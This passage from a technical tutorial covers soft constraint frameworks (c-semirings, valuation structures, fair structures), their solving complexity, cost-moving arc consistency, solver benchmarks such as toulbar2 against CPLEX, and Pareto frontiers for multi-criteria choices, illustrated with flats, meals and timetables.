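If every violation scores −1, the corrected rule gives flat A (0.5, −1), flat B (0.7, −3) and flat C (0.7, −2). The ranking is C, B, A, so the rule separates B from C, which the maximum rule could not do.

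It is still coarser than leximax, because it uses only the worst level. A flat with violations 5 and 3 gets (0.5, −1), and so does a flat with violations 5 and 1. Leximax would rank the second flat higher.

### Valuation structures

Schiex, Fargier and Verfaillie used only one operation in their framework. A valuation structure is a set of degrees of violation with a given total order, so any two degrees are comparable, and a combination rule ∗. We write *a* ≼ *b* when *a* is at most as bad as *b*. The lowest degree, ⊥, means full satisfaction, and the highest, ⊤, means unacceptable violation. As Bistarelli and colleagues present it, the rule has to satisfy these axioms:

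- *a* ∗ *b* = *b* ∗ *a* and (*a* ∗ *b*) ∗ *c* = *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*).
- *a* ∗ ⊥ = *a*.
- If *a* ≼ *b*, then *a* ∗ *c* ≼ *b* ∗ *c*.
- *a* ∗ ⊤ = ⊤.

The last axiom is redundant. Since ⊥ ≼ *a*, the third axiom gives ⊥ ∗ ⊤ ≼ *a* ∗ ⊤. The left side is ⊤, and nothing is higher than ⊤, so *a* ∗ ⊤ = ⊤.

If the degrees of a c-semiring are totally ordered, we get a valuation structure by keeping × as the combination rule and reversing the order, so **0** becomes ⊤ and **1** becomes ⊥. To turn a valuation structure into a c-semiring, we let *a* + *b* be the smaller of the two violations. Distributivity is the only c-semiring axiom that isn't immediate. If *b* ≼ *c*, then *b* + *c* is *b*, and monotonicity gives *a* ∗ *b* ≼ *a* ∗ *c*, so *a* ∗ (*b* + *c*) and (*a* ∗ *b*) + (*a* ∗ *c*) both equal *a* ∗ *b*. The case *c* ≼ *b* works the same way.

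Neither translation changes the value of a complete assignment, but translating can increase the number of constraints. If every valued constraint has a single priority, the meal's pairing constraint becomes four constraints, one for each of its degrees. Translating back produces four graded constraints instead of one, but together they give each pairing its original degree.

Only a totally ordered c-semiring has a counterpart among valuation structures. The c-semiring for Ann, Ben and Carl has none, because some of its sets are incomparable. Bistarelli and colleagues explain that Schiex's framework assumes a total order because this makes solving algorithms much easier to design.

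### Why ignoring repetition leads to the maximum rule

A combination rule is idempotent if *a* ∗ *a* = *a* for every degree *a*, so entering the same constraint twice has no effect. The maximum has this property, but no less drastic rule on a total order does.

Suppose that ∗ is idempotent, and take any two degrees with *b* ≼ *a*. Since ⊥ ≼ *b* ≼ *a*, monotonicity gives

*a* = *a* ∗ ⊥ ≼ *a* ∗ *b* ≼ *a* ∗ *a* = *a*.

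Both ends of the chain are *a*, so *a* ∗ *b* must also be *a*, the worse of the two degrees. The same holds for any other pair, so ∗ is the maximum. Bistarelli and colleagues note that this was already known for triangular conorms, which is what researchers in uncertain reasoning call valuation structures on the numbers from 0 to 1.

Without a total order, an idempotent × in a c-semiring can give a result that is neither *a* nor *b*. The order still determines the result completely, because *a* × *b* is the highest degree that is at most as good as both *a* and *b*. We already know that *a* × *b* ≤ *a* and *a* × *b* ≤ *b*. If another degree *c* also satisfies *c* ≤ *a* and *c* ≤ *b*, then *c* = *c* × *c* ≤ *a* × *b*. For the shared lunch, combining {Ann, Ben} with {Ben, Carl} gives {Ben}, which is neither of the two sets.

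### Why no rule can do both

The sum rule is strictly monotonic, so improving one value always improves the total unless another value already makes the option unacceptable. Formally, if *c* ≺ *a* and *b* is not ⊤, then *c* ∗ *b* ≺ *a* ∗ *b*.

With more than two degrees, no rule is both idempotent and strictly monotonic. The proof needs only one degree *a* between ⊥ and ⊤. Since ⊥ ≺ *a* and *a* is not ⊤, strict monotonicity gives

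*a* = ⊥ ∗ *a* ≺ *a* ∗ *a*,

while idempotence would require *a* ∗ *a* = *a*.

The classical rule can have both properties because it uses only two degrees. With three or more, the modeller has to choose between the two properties. A tenant who wants a flatmate's duplicate rent limit to have no effect must accept that B and C can tie, while making every improvement count means checking the list for duplicates.

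Bistarelli and colleagues consider strict monotonicity the more rational property, but idempotence is convenient for algorithms. A solver often adds constraints that follow from those already in the problem, and under an idempotent rule this doesn't change any option's value.

A rule can also be neither idempotent nor strictly monotonic. Suppose a tenant adds whole-number violations but treats any total of 10 or more as unacceptable. Two violations of 3 give 6 rather than 3, so the rule is not idempotent. It is not strictly monotonic either, because if two violations are both 6, improving one to 5 lowers the total from 12 to 11, which is still unacceptable.

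Other rules behave like the sum for some degrees and like the maximum for others. Bistarelli and colleagues describe a 2004 result by Cooper and Schiex about fair valuation structures, where "fair" roughly means that a solver can take a violation back out of a combined value. Cooper and Schiex showed that every fair structure is a stack of layers. Degrees in the same layer add up, but only the worse of two degrees from different layers counts. The corrected rule that adds only among ties has the same layered structure, with one layer for each level of satisfaction.

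### What happens without some of the axioms

In a c-semiring, + compares two degrees. If we drop the axiom *a* + *a* = *a*, then + can be ordinary addition, and projection adds up the values of the completions instead of picking the best. For example, suppose the diner rejects meat with white wine and accepts the other three meals. If we write 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected" and use ordinary addition and multiplication, projecting onto no attributes gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, the number of acceptable meals. With the c-semiring for classical constraints, the same projection shows only that there is at least one acceptable meal.

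The wine shortcut still works, because it doesn't depend on *a* + *a* = *a*. According to the 2026 retrospective, researchers in probabilistic reasoning had realised by 1991 that a plain semiring is enough to remove attributes one at a time.

Gadducci, Olarte and Valencia (2025) need ordinary addition for a different purpose. In *A Constraint Opinion Model*, they extend the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and others' opinions. In one of their examples of the original model, two people rate a statement at 0.3 and 0.6. The second person weights the first person's opinion at 0.8 and their own at 0.2, so their next opinion is 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.36. Taking the maximum instead of adding would give 0.24, which is lower than both opinions. Gadducci and colleagues replace the single numbers with soft constraints, so that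 an opinion can cover several topics or favour both extremes over the middle.

When + is ordinary addition, the rule that *a* ≤ *b* when *a* + *b* = *b* no longer defines an order. For example, 2 + 5 is 7, not 5. *A Unifying Framework for Semiring-Based Constraint Logic Programming With Negation* (Spaans and Heyninck, 2025) uses a more general definition, the natural order, in which *a* ≤ *b* when there is some *z* with *a* + *z* = *b*. Under this definition, 2 ≤ 5 because 2 + 3 = 5.

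We can define *a* ≤ *b* to mean that *a* + *b* = *b*, or that *a* + *z* = *b* for some *z*, which is called the natural order. The two definitions agree whenever *a* + *a* = *a* holds for all degrees. If *a* + *b* = *b*, then *z* = *b* satisfies the second definition. Conversely, if *a* + *z* = *b*, then *a* + *b* = *a* + *a* + *z* = *a* + *z* = *b*. If the semiring contains negative numbers under ordinary addition, the natural order can rank two different degrees below each other. For example, 0 ≤ 3 because 0 + 3 = 3, and 3 ≤ 0 because 3 + (−3) = 0.

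Spaans and Heyninck study logic programs, which derive conclusions from rules. In one of their examples, a person can reach a destination by train at a cost of 2 or by car at a cost of 3. With the c-semiring for costs, the program derives a cost of 2, the lower of the two. If + is ordinary addition, the program adds the values from separate rules for the same conclusion, so two rules that each give 5 lead to 10.

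Spaans and Heyninck also correct an argument in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi, 1997) that every set of degrees in a c-semiring, even an infinite one, has a best common bound. The argument assumes that + is defined for infinitely many degrees, which isn't true of every c-semiring. Their counterexample uses costs that are fractions. The fractions greater than √2 come as close to √2 as we like, but √2 itself is not a fraction, so no fraction can be their best common bound. This doesn't affect problems with finitely many options, such as the flats, but it matters for programs whose rules can keep producing new values.

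Other work generalises + and × but keeps the constraints hard, so a candidate is either a solution or not. *New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* (2025) extends dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from solutions of smaller ones, to any semiring whose × is commutative. The paper leaves open whether each candidate could have a semiring value, as with soft constraints.

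### When do two semirings give the same calculus?

The fuzzy and possibilistic rows of the table differ only in how they label the degrees, and so do the probabilistic and weighted rows. Mathematicians call such semirings isomorphic, which means that we can match their degrees one to one so that +, ×, **0** and **1** correspond. The constraints that we can build from a semiring's degrees over a fixed set of attributes, together with combination and projection, form a system called a valuation algebra. Guan (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Semiring-Induced Valuation Algebra Isomorphisms and Semiring Isomorphisms*, asks how isomorphism between semirings relates to isomorphism between their valuation algebras.

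The easy direction is that isomorphic semirings have isomorphic systems of constraints, because we get the same result whether we relabel the degrees before or after combining and projecting.

The other direction is harder, because two systems of constraints might match in some way that doesn't come from relabelling degrees. Guan proves that the semirings must still be isomorphic if both satisfy two conditions. The first is that *a* + *a* = *a*, which every c-semiring satisfies. The second is that if *a* × *a* = *a* and *a* is not **0**, then combining *a* with another degree that is not **0** never gives **0**.

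All six rows of the table meet the second condition, since two acceptable degrees never combine into an unacceptable one. For instance, a sum of costs is infinite only if one of the costs is. The sets of diners don't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, because {Ann} and {Carl} are both better than the empty set but their intersection is empty.

The six rows therefore contain four different calculi: classical, fuzzy or possibilistic, probabilistic or weighted, and leximax. The classical calculus has only two degrees, and of the other three, only the fuzzy one is idempotent. In leximax, no number of mild violations outweighs a single worse one, whereas in the weighted calculus enough small penalties add up to more than any finite penalty.

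## How hard is it to find the best option under each rule?

Ranking three flats is easy under every rule, because it only requires combining three degrees for each flat and comparing the results. Finding the best option becomes difficult when there are too many to list. A school with 50 courses and ten time slots has 10⁵⁰ possible timetables. A computer that graded a billion of them per second would need more than 10³³ years, so a solver has to find the best timetable without looking at most of them.

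Bistarelli and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that computing the best value is NP-hard. If a method could do it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers think this is impossible. Computing the best value is NP-hard because soft constraints include hard constraints as a special case. For example, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ is NP-hard. If a clash between neighbours has degree ⊤ and everything else has degree 0, the best value is 0 exactly when such a colouring exists, under both the sum rule and the maximum rule.

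### When the rule makes the difference

When every attribute has two values and every constraint involves at most two attributes, finding the best option is easy under the maximum rule but still hard under the sum rule.

For the maximum rule, a solver can choose a threshold *t* and check whether some option has no violation above *t*. This is a classical constraint problem in which every combination with a degree above *t* is forbidden. With two values per attribute and two attributes per constraint, the problem is 2-SAT. Each forbidden combination gives two implications. If *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 must not occur together, then *x* = 0 forces *y* = 1, and *y* = 0 forces *x* = 1. The solver sets *x* to 0 and follows the forced values. If this leads to a contradiction, it tries *x* = 1, and if that also fails, there is no solution. If either value works, the solver can keep all the values it has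 set, because any constraint that could still restrict another attribute would already have forced a value. It never has to undo an earlier success, so the search takes polynomial time.

The solver then has to find the lowest threshold that works. With *n* levels of violation, it starts in the middle and halves the range after each answer, so it needs to solve about log₂(*n*) yes-or-no problems, or ten for a thousand levels. The same reduction works for any number of values and any scopes, so a maximum-rule problem is never much harder than the classical problems behind it. Those classical problems can be NP-hard themselves. *The Complexity of Valued Constraint Satisfaction* (Jeavons, Krokhin and Živný) gives the example of two-valued attributes in groups of three, where the three must not all be equal.

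A teacher wants to split a class into two groups and keep quarrelling pupils apart. Under the sum rule, each quarrelling pair in the same group adds 1 to the total. Finding the split with the lowest total is the Max-Cut problem, which Jeavons and colleagues use to show that minimising a sum of costs is NP-hard even when each attribute has two values and each constraint involves two attributes. Max-Cut is a case of MAX-2SAT, where each condition forbids one combination of values for two attributes and the aim is to break as few conditions as possible. "Keep these two apart" becomes two conditions, that they are not both in group 1 and that they are not both in group 2. If the pupils are together, exactly one of these fails.

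The threshold method doesn't help here, because "the total is at most 7" is a condition on all the attributes at once, not on two at a time.

The teacher's problem is easy under the maximum rule partly because the rule only distinguishes splits that separate every quarrelling pair from splits that don't. If no split separates them all, every split ties at 1, whether it leaves one pair together or twenty. Every violation here has the same level, so leximax breaks these ties by counting the pairs left together, which makes it as hard as the sum rule.

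### Removing one attribute at a time

Some problems with many options are easy because of how their constraints connect. In the earlier meal example, a solver could start by removing wine from the pairing constraint. Repeating this step for every attribute is called variable elimination.

Suppose a diner chooses a starter, a main course and a wine. One constraint grades the starter with the main course, and the other grades the main course with the wine, using the same pairing costs as before:

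| | Fish | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 6 | 2 |
| Salad | 4 | 5 |
| White wine | 0 | 7 |
| Red wine | 2 | 3 |

The attributes form a chain, with the main course in the middle. Under the sum rule, elimination goes as follows:

1. Remove the wine. The best wine costs 0 with fish (white) and 3 with meat (red).
2. Remove the main course. With soup, the best total is min(6 + 0, 2 + 3) = 5. With salad, it is min(4 + 0, 5 + 3) = 4.
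3. Remove the starter. The best total is min(5, 4) = 4.

Going back through the choices gives salad, fish and white wine. For the maximum rule, we only replace each addition with a maximum. Soup then gets min(max(6, 0), max(2, 3)) = 3 and salad gets min(max(4, 0), max(5, 3)) = 4, so the best meal is soup, meat and red wine.

Like the earlier shortcut, this relies only on distributivity. The first constraint doesn't involve wine, so the solver can pick the best wine for each main course before it combines the two constraints. The saving is small for three attributes, but in a chain of 20 attributes with ten values each, elimination goes through about 1,900 pairs of values instead of 10²⁰ assignments.

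When the constraints don't form a chain, the time and memory needed depend on how many attributes the solver must consider together at each step. We can draw a graph with a line between any two attributes that appear in the same constraint. To remove an attribute, the solver combines all the constraints that mention it and creates a new constraint over its neighbours. If there are *k* neighbours and every attribute has *d* values, the solver goes through *d*ᵏ⁺¹ combinations and stores *d*ᵏ results.

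The order in which attributes are removed affects how large the tables get. If one attribute shares constraints with 20 others that share none with each other, removing it first creates a table over all 20, while removing the 20 first only creates tables over one attribute. The treewidth of the graph is the largest number of neighbours any attribute has when it is removed, under the order that makes this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and *n* attributes that are all connected to each other have treewidth *n* − 1.

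*New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm that takes about *d*ᵏ steps for treewidth *k*, ignoring polynomial factors. It also shows that no algorithm can improve on this power of *d* in general unless a standard conjecture about the hardness of logical satisfiability is false. Since the algorithm doesn't need comparison to be idempotent, it can also count how many solutions share the lowest cost. Each degree then pairs a cost with a count. Combining two pairs adds the costs and multiplies the counts, while comparing them keeps the pair with the lower cost, or adds the counts if the costs are equal.

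If 50 courses must all have different time slots, every course is connected to every other, so the treewidth is 49 and elimination saves almost no work.

### Why an implied constraint can spoil a sum

For problems with high treewidth, exact solvers mostly use branch and bound. The search is shorter if the solver has a high lower bound on the total cost of every way to complete a partial assignment.

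Solvers for classical constraints save time by adding constraints that follow from the others. The most common method, arc consistency, removes a value of one attribute if no value of a neighbouring attribute is compatible with it. A soft version would look for penalties that are unavoidable once an attribute has a certain value.

We can try this on the earlier two-attribute meal, where fish costs 4 by itself, meat costs 0, and the pairing costs are as above. Every wine costs at least 3 with meat, so suppose the solver adds a constraint that gives meat a cost of 3. Under the maximum rule nothing changes, because meat with red wine already had a violation of 3 and meat with white wine had 7. Under the sum rule, meat with red wine goes from 3 to 6, so fish with white wine, at 4, wrongly appears to be the best meal.

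An idempotent rule avoids this error. The 2026 retrospective explains that under a rule such as the sum, the same procedure may also run forever, because each round can add the same costs again.

### Moving costs instead of copying them

The repair is to subtract from one constraint whatever the solver adds to another. Instead of copying the 3 from the pairing constraint, the solver moves it:

1. Take 3 off both pairings with meat, leaving 0 with red wine and 4 with white, and add 3 to the cost of meat itself.
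2. Fish now costs 4 and meat costs 3, so every main course costs at least 3. Take 3 off both and put it into a constant that applies to every meal.

| Meal | Before (main course + pairing) | After (constant + main course + pairing) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white wine | 4 + 0 | 3 + 1 + 0 | 4 |
| Fish, red wine | 4 + 2 | 3 + 1 + 2 | 6 |
| Meat, red wine | 0 + 3 | 3 + 0 + 0 | 3 |
| Meat, white wine | 0 + 7 | 3 + 0 + 4 | 7 |

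Every meal's total is the same as before, but the constant is now a lower bound of 3 on all of them. Before the move, each constraint could reach 0 by itself, so checking them separately gave a lower bound of 0. A solver can now stop as soon as it finds meat with red wine, because that meal's total is 3.

In *Arc consistency for soft constraints*, Cooper and Schiex call this kind of move a projection when it goes from a larger scope to a single attribute, and an extension when it goes the other way. Infinite costs are an exception to the bookkeeping because ∞ + ∞ = ∞, so the solver can copy them freely, as in classical arc consistency.

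Extensions are useful because a conflict may involve several constraints. Montalbano and colleagues describe a chain of four attributes, each with value *a* or *b*. The first attribute costs 1 if it is *a*, the last costs 1 if it is *b*, and each neighbouring pair costs 1 if it goes from *b* to *a*. Each constraint can cost 0 on its own, but they can't all cost 0 together. If the first attribute is *b* and no pair goes from *b* to *a*, then the last attribute is also *b* and costs 1. Seven moves along the chain establish a lower bound of 1.

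Virtual arc consistency finds such conflicts by forbidding every value or combination of values with a positive cost, then running ordinary arc consistency. If this leaves an attribute with no values, the sequence of deletions shows which costs to move.

The order of the moves can change the lower bound. Suppose fish costs 1 with either wine, and meat costs 1 by itself plus another 1 with red wine. If the solver first moves the cost of 1 from fish's pairings to fish itself, both main courses cost 1 and the lower bound rises to 1. If it first moves the cost of 1 from red wine's pairings to red wine itself, the only pairing cost left is 1 for fish with white wine. No further projection is possible, and the bound stays at 0. Cooper and Schiex give a similar example and prove that finding the sequence with the highest bound is NP-complete for the moves they allow.

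### Which rules allow a repair?

Moving costs works in fair valuation structures, which we have described only roughly so far. Cooper and Schiex require that, for any two degrees *a* ≼ *b*, there is a largest degree *c* such that *a* ∗ *c* = *b*. They write this degree as *b* ⊖ *a*. Moving *a* from a constraint with degree *v* to one with degree *u* then leaves the combination unchanged:

(*u* ∗ *a*) ∗ (*v* ⊖ *a*) = *u* ∗ *v*.

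For finite costs under the sum rule, *b* ⊖ *a* is ordinary subtraction. Under the maximum rule, *b* ⊖ *a* is *b*, so copying is safe without compensation.

In one example of an unfair structure, a company planning for a factory fire puts human lives before money and treats any financial loss beyond bankruptcy as equally bad. One death with no financial loss is therefore worse than bankruptcy with no deaths. But combining bankruptcy with another outcome can never give one death and no financial loss, because the financial loss stays at its maximum.

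Their example of driver penalties is fair and shows the general pattern. Minor offences add penalty points up to a maximum of 12, while serious offences add years of suspension. Any suspension makes the points irrelevant. The degrees therefore form two layers, one for points and one for years. The borders of the layers are 0 points, 12 points and permanent suspension, the only degrees that stay the same when combined with themselves.

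Cooper and Schiex showed in 2004 that every fair structure is a stack of layers like these. Addition within a layer may have a cap, as it does for the points. The sum rule has a single layer from 0 to ∞, while under the maximum rule every degree is a border. Working algorithms already existed for the maximum rule, so researchers could concentrate on addition.

Leximax on lists is not fair, because merging (3) with another list can never give (5). Cooper and Schiex mention that one can remedy this by enlarging the set of degrees to include the missing differences or by translating the problem into a weighted one.

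### The best possible lower bound

A solver could choose all the amounts to move at once instead of making one move after another. It would look for the amounts that make the constant as large as possible without making any cost negative. If the amounts can be fractions, this is a linear program.

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a version of the original problem that allows mixtures of values. A mixture gives each value of an attribute a share, and the shares for each attribute add up to 1. It also gives shares to the combinations of values in each constraint, which must agree with the shares of the single attributes. The lowest cost of any mixture therefore equals the highest lower bound obtainable by moving costs.

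This bound can be too low, as it is for three pupils who all quarrel with each other. Any split into two groups leaves at least two of them together, so the lowest cost is 1. A mixture can put each pupil half in group 1 and half in group 2. For each pair, it gives a half share to "first pupil in group 1, second in group 2" and a half share to the reverse. No pair shares a group, so the mixture costs 0, and no moves can raise the lower bound above 0. Once the solver branches by putting one pupil in group 1, however, each of the other two costs 1 if placed in that group, and the pair still costs 1 if they are together. Moving these costs raises the bound to 1.

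Montalbano and colleagues note that solving this linear program exactly is often too slow. Programs of this form are as hard to solve as linear programs in general, and a solver would have to solve one at every step of the search. Soft arc consistency finds good amounts faster, though they may not be the best.

The connection to linear programming also works for constraints too large for a table. Sewa and colleagues use it for "all different". In one of their examples, three attributes must take three different values, which we can read as three courses in three time slots. Each course has its own costs:

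| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, before | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Course 2, before | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Course 3, before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Course 1, after | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Course 2, after | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Course 3, after | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each course has a slot with cost 0, so bounding the courses separately gives a total of 0. But courses 1 and 2 both have cost 0 only in slot 2, and the lowest total cost with every course in a different slot is 2. A standard algorithm for assignment problems finds this timetable and the dual solution together. The dual solution gives the new costs in the lower half of the table, along with a constant of 2. All six permitted timetables keep their totals. For instance, putting courses 1, 2 and 3 in slots 1, 2 and 3 costs 3 + 0 + 0 before the change and 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 after it, where the 2 is the constant. Other constraints can use the new costs to raise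 the bound further.

### Which cost functions are easy?

A bound on treewidth limits which attributes can share constraints. Another approach allows any connections but limits the cost functions. A set of allowed cost functions over a fixed domain is called a language, and complexity theorists have determined which languages make it easy to find the best option under the sum rule.

When a language has only finite costs, it can be solved in polynomial time if the linear program solves it, and it is NP-hard otherwise. *The complexity of finite-valued CSPs* (Thapper and Živný, 2012) proved the hardness result using a technique from *The power of linear programming for valued CSPs* (Kolmogorov, 2012). Kolmogorov also gave a polynomial-time test for whether the linear program solves a given language. The previous condition involved infinitely many inequalities.

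The most important easy functions are the submodular ones. If the values of each attribute have an order, we can take any two assignments *x* and *y* and form two new ones. One has the smaller value for each attribute and the other has the larger value. A function *f* is submodular if the new pair never costs more than the old one:

*f*(min(*x*, *y*)) + *f*(max(*x*, *y*)) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

With two attributes and values 0 and 1, this condition is *f*(0, 0) + *f*(1, 1) ≤ *f*(0, 1) + *f*(1, 0). If a teacher wants friends in the same group, the penalty is 1 when they are apart, which satisfies the condition because 0 + 0 ≤ 1 + 1. If a teacher wants to separate quarrelling pupils, the penalty is 1 when they are together, which violates the condition because 1 + 1 > 0 + 0. Keeping friends together is therefore easy, even if each pupil also prefers one of the groups, while separating quarrelling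 pupils is Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. With three groups, keeping friends together also becomes NP-hard when pupils have such preferences.

Any function of a single attribute is submodular, because the smaller and larger of two values are those same two values. The earlier penalty |*x* − *y*|ʳ for the gap between two attributes is also submodular. A problem made up only of submodular functions can be solved in polynomial time, whatever its treewidth.

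Infinite costs make the classification harder, because it must also cover classical constraint problems. Kozik and Ochremiak's *Algebraic Properties of Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2014) proposed a criterion for separating easy languages from hard ones, and proved that every language it classes as hard is NP-hard. Kolmogorov, Krokhin and Rolínek showed in *The Complexity of General-Valued CSPs* (2015) that each remaining language is easy whenever it is easy to decide if an acceptable assignment exists. Their algorithm first settles which assignments are acceptable and then uses the linear program to minimise the cost. In 2017, Bulatov and Zhuk independently proved that deciding if an acceptable assignment exists is always either easy or NP-hard. Together, these results mean that every finite language of cost functions on a finite domain is either easy or NP-hard.

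### What current solvers can do

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the performance of solvers on real problems is a separate matter. The solver toulbar2, which researchers in Toulouse develop as open-source software, uses branch and bound with soft arc consistency. In 2025, Montalbano and colleagues extended its virtual arc consistency to linear constraints, such as a limit on a weighted sum. They compared it with CPLEX, IBM's integer programming solver, and Choco, a constraint solver that doesn't move costs between constraints. With time limits between 20 minutes and an hour, the solvers completed the following numbers of problems:

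| Collection | Problems | toulbar2 | CPLEX | Choco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programs (MIPLIB 2017) | 184 | 17 | 100 | 14 |
| Protein design | 30 | 28 | 19 | 0 |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2007 | 77 | 67 | 67 | 16 |
| XCSP 2022 | 158 | 57 | 63 | 41 |
| XCSP 2023 | 155 | 22 | 39 | 20 |
| Quadratic assignment (QAPLIB) | 132 | 32 | 22 | 17 |

CPLEX does far better than toulbar2 on integer programs, which it was designed to solve. Toulbar2 does better on protein design and quadratic assignment, where attributes have many values and most costs depend on pairs of attributes. The new method raised the lower bounds considerably on some collections, but that didn't always lead to more solved problems. On the integer programs, the average quality of the first bound rose from 59% to 65%, where 100% would match the best known solution, but the solver completed only one more problem than it did with the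 older virtual arc consistency.

Sewa and colleagues published their "all different" method in 2026. They tested it on a version of the queens puzzle, where a player places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and each square has a cost. With this method, toulbar2 found a provably best placement in 129 of 140 puzzles, compared with 106 when it split "all different" into a separate constraint for each pair.

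The XCSP competitions test constraint solvers on a common set of problems. Sewa and colleagues took the 40 problems from the 2024 Mini COP category that contain an "all different" constraint and recalculated the scores with their new version of toulbar2 included. It scored 24.5 points, against 23.5 for Google's CP-SAT. Both solved 22 problems, and CP-SAT was generally faster. These problems suit the new method, so the scores can't show which solver is better overall, but Sewa and colleagues report that toulbar2 went on to win a gold medal in the Mini COP category in 2025.

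Quadratic assignment problems remain difficult for toulbar2, CP-SAT and CPLEX. A typical one is placing departments in a building, where the cost of each pair depends on the traffic and distance between them. With 20 minutes per problem, the 2026 version of toulbar2 found a solution and proved it optimal for 33 of the 132 problems, compared with 25 for CP-SAT and 22 for CPLEX. toulbar2 found a valid solution for 131 of them, on average within 3.9% of the best known cost.

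## What if the preferences share no common scale?

The sum rule and the maximum rule both need a common scale on which the tenant can compare rent with commute. Flat A has degrees of violation 5 for rent and 0 for commute, while flat C has 3 for both. If the tenant knows only that lower rents and shorter commutes are better, they can't use either rule to choose between the two flats.

Decision theorists call degrees commensurable if they share a common scale. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Optimization with Lexicographic and Weighted Average Preference Models*, George, Razak and Wilson (2015) give oil drilling as an example where the degrees are not commensurable, since a company has to weigh profit against environmental damage.

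### How a common scale slips in

A modeller can assume a common scale without noticing. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give an example with two situations, one with plausibility 1 and the other with plausibility 0.5. There are four outcomes, *x*₁ to *x*₄, from best to worst. Option *f* leads to *x*₁ in the first situation and *x*₄ in the second, while option *g* leads to *x*₂ and *x*₃. A cautious rule gives each option the value

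min over all situations of max(1 − plausibility, utility of the outcome),

so a bad outcome counts for less in a less plausible situation. Here are the results for two sets of utilities:

| Utilities of *x*₁ to *x*₄ | Value of *f* | Value of *g* | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4 | min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.3 | *f* |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7 | *g* |

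Both rows put the outcomes in the same order. The choice changes because the rule compares utilities with plausibilities, and the utilities are all below 0.5 in the first row and all above it in the second. The same problem affects fuzzy constraints with priorities if we read the situations as constraints and their plausibility as priority. A modeller who knows the order of the priorities and the order of the degrees still has to decide how priorities compare with degrees.

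### One scale for each criterion

We can avoid assuming a common scale by keeping the scales separate. A criterion here is a group of constraints that share a scale, such as all the constraints on monetary cost. In their 1999 paper, Bistarelli and colleagues give each criterion its own c-semiring and make the degree of an option a list with one entry per criterion. The operations + and × work on each entry separately, and the lists with these operations form another c-semiring, called the product.

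The criteria can even use different rules for combining values. In the paper's example, the planner of a computer network wants to minimise total computing time, which is a sum, and to maximise the work of the least used computer, which is a minimum.

The order of a product is Pareto dominance, so one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. On rent and commute alone, A has (5, 0) and C has (3, 3). C is better on rent and A is better on commute, so they are incomparable. With noise as a third criterion, C dominates B, but A remains incomparable with both.

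Suppose a flat next to the office costs 1,600 euros, which is more than the tenant can pay. Its degrees are (∞, 0), and C doesn't dominate it, because C has a worse commute. The unacceptable degree of the product is (∞, ∞), so to treat the rent limit as a hard constraint, the modeller has to assign ∞ on every criterion to any flat that exceeds it.

### A best value that no option has

As with the shared lunch for Ann, Ben and Carl, the best value of a problem may belong to no option. In the product of two cost scales, + takes the smaller number in each entry, so the best value for A and C is

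(5, 0) + (3, 3) = (min(5, 3), min(0, 3)) = (3, 0).

Combining the lowest price with the shortest commute gives a flat for 1,150 euros, 30 minutes from work, but no such flat is on the market. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call this combination the ideal point. It is still a bound, since no flat can beat it on either criterion.

However, relying on the ideal point can make branch and bound search a branch needlessly. Suppose a solver has already found flats with degrees (4, 0) and (3, 2), and its next branch contains only A and C. The first flat dominates A and the second dominates C, so the branch is useless. But neither flat dominates the branch's ideal point, (3, 0), so a solver that checks only that point has to search the branch.

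The solver could stop if it kept the set {(5, 0), (3, 3)} as its bound. This suggests a different c-semiring, in which each degree is a set of lists, none of which dominates another. To compare two sets, we merge them and remove any dominated lists. To combine them, we add every list in one set to every list in the other and again remove any dominated lists. The best value of a problem is its Pareto frontier, the set of values of all undominated options.

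For example, suppose the tenant also needs a parking space. One next to the flat adds 50 euros to the rent, or (1, 0), and a free one adds a ten-minute walk, or (0, 2). Combining the two sets gives

{(5, 0), (3, 3)} × {(1, 0), (0, 2)} = {(6, 0), (5, 2), (4, 3), (3, 5)}.

All four combinations are undominated, and the frontier can keep doubling with each new choice. If the first choice is between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the next between (2, 0) and (0, 2), then (4, 0) and (0, 4), and so on, every combination has a different first entry but the same total, so none dominates another. Ten such choices produce 1,024 undominated values.

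Rollon and Larrosa used such sets in a branch-and-bound search. They calculated the bounds with a simplified form of variable elimination that splits tables that become too large. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2013), in *Multi-objective Constraint Optimization with Tradeoffs*, limit the size of the bounding sets by replacing several lists with one that is at least as good as all of them. For instance, (5, 0) can replace (6, 0) and (5, 2). If the limit is one list per set, the bound is the ideal point again, so the limit controls how much accuracy the solver gives up to save time.

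Moving costs between constraints is also harder with sets, because one set can't always be subtracted from another. For example, no set combined with {(1, 2), (2, 1)} gives {(3, 3)} alone. The 2026 retrospective by Bistarelli and colleagues cites a 2012 paper by Bistarelli, Gadducci and others that extends arc consistency to semirings without differences and applies it to problems with several objectives. This problem doesn't arise if every criterion uses the maximum rule, because the product is then idempotent and a solver can copy degrees freely.

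### Computing the whole frontier

In *Bi-Objective Discrete Graphical Model Optimization*, Buchet, Allouche and colleagues (2024) find the frontier for two criteria by solving a series of ordinary weighted problems with toulbar2. We can follow their method on the three quiet flats, whose degrees for rent and commute are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). No weighted sum selects the compromise, (6, 6).

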